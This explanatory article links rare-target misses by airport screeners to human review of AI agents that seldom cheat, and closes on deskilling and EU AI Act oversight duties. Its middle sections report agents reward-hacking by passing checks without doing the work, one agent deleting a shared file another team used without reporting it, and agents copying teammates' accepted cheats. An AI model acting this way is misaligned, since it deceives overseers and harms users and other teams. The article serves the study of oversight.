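The effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including making people wait before they answered and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. One group of researchers eliminated the effect by asking people to point out the item that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. But this method flags an item in every bag, and when other researchers then asked people whether that item really was a target, the effect returned.

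### Planting fictional threats

Many countries require airports to use a system called threat image projection. It works like this:

1. A traveller's bag goes through the X-ray machine.
2. The software sometimes adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of the bag.
3. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat.
4. A message reveals at once that the threat was fictional and whether the screener caught it.
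5. The airport keeps the results. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take more training.

The system gives screeners feedback on their mistakes that they would not otherwise get. If a screener misses a real knife, the traveller walks away with it and the screener never finds out.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea in four experiments with students. In the first, 102 people looked for a letter T among 12 shapes, most of them slightly crooked Ls. They did 250 ordinary searches without feedback, and 10 percent of these contained a T. In one part of the experiment, they also did 50 extra searches with feedback. Some people did the extra searches in a single block, and half of those searches contained a T. For the others, the extra searches were scattered among the ordinary ones and all contained a T. Both methods helped people find more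 of the Ts in the ordinary searches, without more false alarms.

The second experiment showed an important limit. Its 160 participants looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied which letter they planted. The table shows how much people improved at finding each letter in the ordinary searches. d is based on each person's own change, as in the Spanish spelling trial.

| Share of planted targets that were this letter | Improvement (d) |
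|---|---|
| None | −0.16 (no reliable change) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| All | 0.82 |

People became much better at finding the letter the researchers planted, but no better at finding one they never planted. The third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 people, suggests why. With planted targets, people looked at about as many items as before (16.8 against 16.5) but looked first at those resembling the letter that was planted more often. They missed 12.5 percent of targets because they never looked at them, down from 17.8 percent. The share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change reliably.

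If the same is true at airports, screeners who practise on fictional guns may get better at finding guns but not at finding an unfamiliar kind of bomb. Becker and colleagues expect real threats to vary much more than the letters in their experiment did, which could make planting less effective. But they suggest that planting a mix of guns, knives and bombs might lead people to look for weapons in general. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group, people who practised on some guns and knives got better at finding other guns and knives.

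The fourth experiment tested whether the feedback mattered. Planted targets helped even when nobody told people whether they had found them, apparently because people came to expect more targets. People who got feedback found 75 percent of the targets overall, and those who didn't found 68 percent. But this advantage was not reliably larger in the part with planted targets than in the part without them, so the feedback group may simply have been better at searching. In this experiment, planting targets seems to have mattered more than giving feedback.

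The planted targets were also very common. In the scattered version of the first experiment, there were twice as many planted targets as real ones, and one search in six contained a planted target. An airport that planted targets this often would slow its queues considerably. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* adds that false alarms also rose when Wolfe's group used short blocks with many targets and feedback, and each false alarm means opening someone's bag.

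Evidence from real airports is thin. According to Becker and colleagues, a study by Catchpole and co-authors found that detection rose at airports that had adopted threat image projection compared with those that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopted it early may also have been better run. Governments keep the performance data secret, so outside researchers can't check how well the system works or which settings work best. According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve detection over having two people check each image, although both methods could be better than one person working without planted cases.

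### Reviewing an agent that rarely cheats

People who review the work of AI agents may soon face the screeners' problem. An agent can cheat on a task by satisfying the automatic check without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures how often this happens. In December 2026, it listed average cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

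The rate comes from test scenarios and could be higher or lower in ordinary use. The lowest rates probably also depend on very few cases. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would have been 125 runs, and 0.8 percent would be a single run. Gray Swan must have done somewhat more runs than that, because it gives another model a rate of 1.1 percent, which is impossible with 125.

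At a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, someone who reviews 250 runs would encounter about two cases, which makes it hard to learn how well they detect cheating. About 13 percent of such batches would contain no cheating, so even a perfect reviewer would find none in them. A reviewer who misses 40 percent of cases would find none in about 30 percent of batches. Someone who finds nothing in 250 runs therefore can't tell whether the agent behaved well or the review was poor. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of skill, because a reviewer who approved every run unread would be right 99.2 percent of the time.

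Rarer cheating is still an improvement. If reviewers missed cheats at the rates that Wolfe's group found for tools, they would overlook about 13 in 1,000 runs by an agent that cheats 8 percent of the time, and two or three in 1,000 runs by an agent that cheats 0.8 percent of the time. But those rates may not apply, because reading an agent's work takes longer and involves more reasoning than glancing at an X-ray.

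A company could plant cheats in the work its reviewers see, as airports do with weapons. If it added 25 to the 250 runs, about one run in ten would contain a cheat. The company could also measure how many planted cheats each reviewer caught, although 25 cases give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who caught 15 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 39 to 79 percent.

The results for the T and the O suggest a weakness in this plan. Reviewers would probably get better at finding the cheats the company had thought of, but might not get better at finding others. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Reviewers who had practised only on agents that tampered with tests might not think to ask whose file it was.

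### Does less practice make people worse at catching AI errors?

Researchers have hardly tested directly whether doing a task with AI makes people worse at checking AI work. A good test would have some people do a task for months with AI and others without it, then ask both groups to review the same AI work containing known errors. The errors would have to be common enough that boredom didn't hide a difference in skill. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this.

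The closest evidence is indirect. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers were worse at finding faults after using an assistant, but they were learning a new library, not reviewing an agent's work. The doctors in Sánchez's review who followed wrong AI advice may simply have trusted it too much.

Knowledge probably helps people catch errors, since Amy could not have looked for a depreciation difference she did not know existed. But nobody has measured how much it helps people who check AI. The effect may be smaller than that of rarity, which quadruples misses among people whose skill hasn't changed. If so, an employer who wants better oversight might gain more by planting test cases than by having staff practise without AI. The two could also work together, because a planted fault is useful practice only for someone who can understand it.

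### When lost skill might not matter

Losing a skill is often harmless. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give as examples joined-up handwriting, which typing has replaced, and changing gears by hand. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that could be spent learning a useful one. In an article on AI and expertise, Athow (2025) notes that people once saw deskilling as the natural shedding of obsolete tasks.

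The accounting firm's experience partly supports this view. The software wrote better reports than the accountants did and gave them time for other work. According to an article by Rinta-Kahila (2024), the firm's accounting manager still considers such software highly beneficial and blames the trouble on complacency. If the firm had kept the software, the missing skill might never have caused a problem. The software's maker still had that skill, and the firm could hire its consultants when needed, much as most drivers rely on a mechanic.

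The argument is weaker when somebody else decides whether the tool remains available. Managers, not the accountants, chose to give up the software, and they had not realised how much staff depended on it. A firm that can't do a task without its supplier also has little power to bargain over the price. Tax law in the firm's country changes every year, so staff would still need the skill if the software's maker fell behind or misread a new rule. As in the industrial plants Bainbridge described, the person who takes over will do so when something unusual has happened.

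Automatic tests can replace some human checking, but not all of it. Programmers already use these tests, which stay just as accurate after 200 clean runs, when a person might be bored. For many errors, a good test is better than a skilled reader. But tests alone can't rule out reward hacking, which consists of passing the check without doing the work. Someone also has to decide what to test, and the accountants could not have asked for a test of something they had forgotten.

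Other AI systems could review the work instead, but their reviews don't fully prevent cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

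Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection once other agents have seen it. In experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it even when it was marked as rejected. In another experiment, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. That is close to the 34 percent who cheated after an AI reviewer's rejection, though the conditions may have differed. An AI reviewer that caught every cheat would still keep bad work from reaching the user, however many agents cheated. The experiments are more worrying if the reviewer sometimes misses a cheat, because nearly every agent that sees an accepted cheat copies it.

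Vaid's rates are also far above the 0.8 percent that Gray Swan found for one model. The gap is due partly to different models and partly to the set-up, since Vaid's agents knew in that first round that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A reviewer, human or AI, can't assume that a low rate in one setting will hold in another.

AI reviewers are thus a good reason to keep less human skill, but someone still has to find out how often the AI is wrong by judging at least a sample of its decisions without its help. That sample could be small, and a few well-practised people could handle it, whereas the accounting firm had relied on one person, who left. Most of a company's staff could then lose the skill without much harm, provided that the company knows who still has it.

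### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and those in certain medical devices. The companies that build such a system must design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

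The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A wider duty, which took effect on 2 February 2025, required organisations to take steps to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, whether or not the system is high-risk. The Commission's proposal would replace this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training.

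The act does not define how much competence is enough. It doesn't require overseers to practise the task without AI or to take tests with planted errors, as airport screeners do. An employer might therefore try to comply by sending staff on a course. The accounting firm held internal training on fixed assets throughout the years it used its software, but Amy remembered often not listening because the software already handled the rules.
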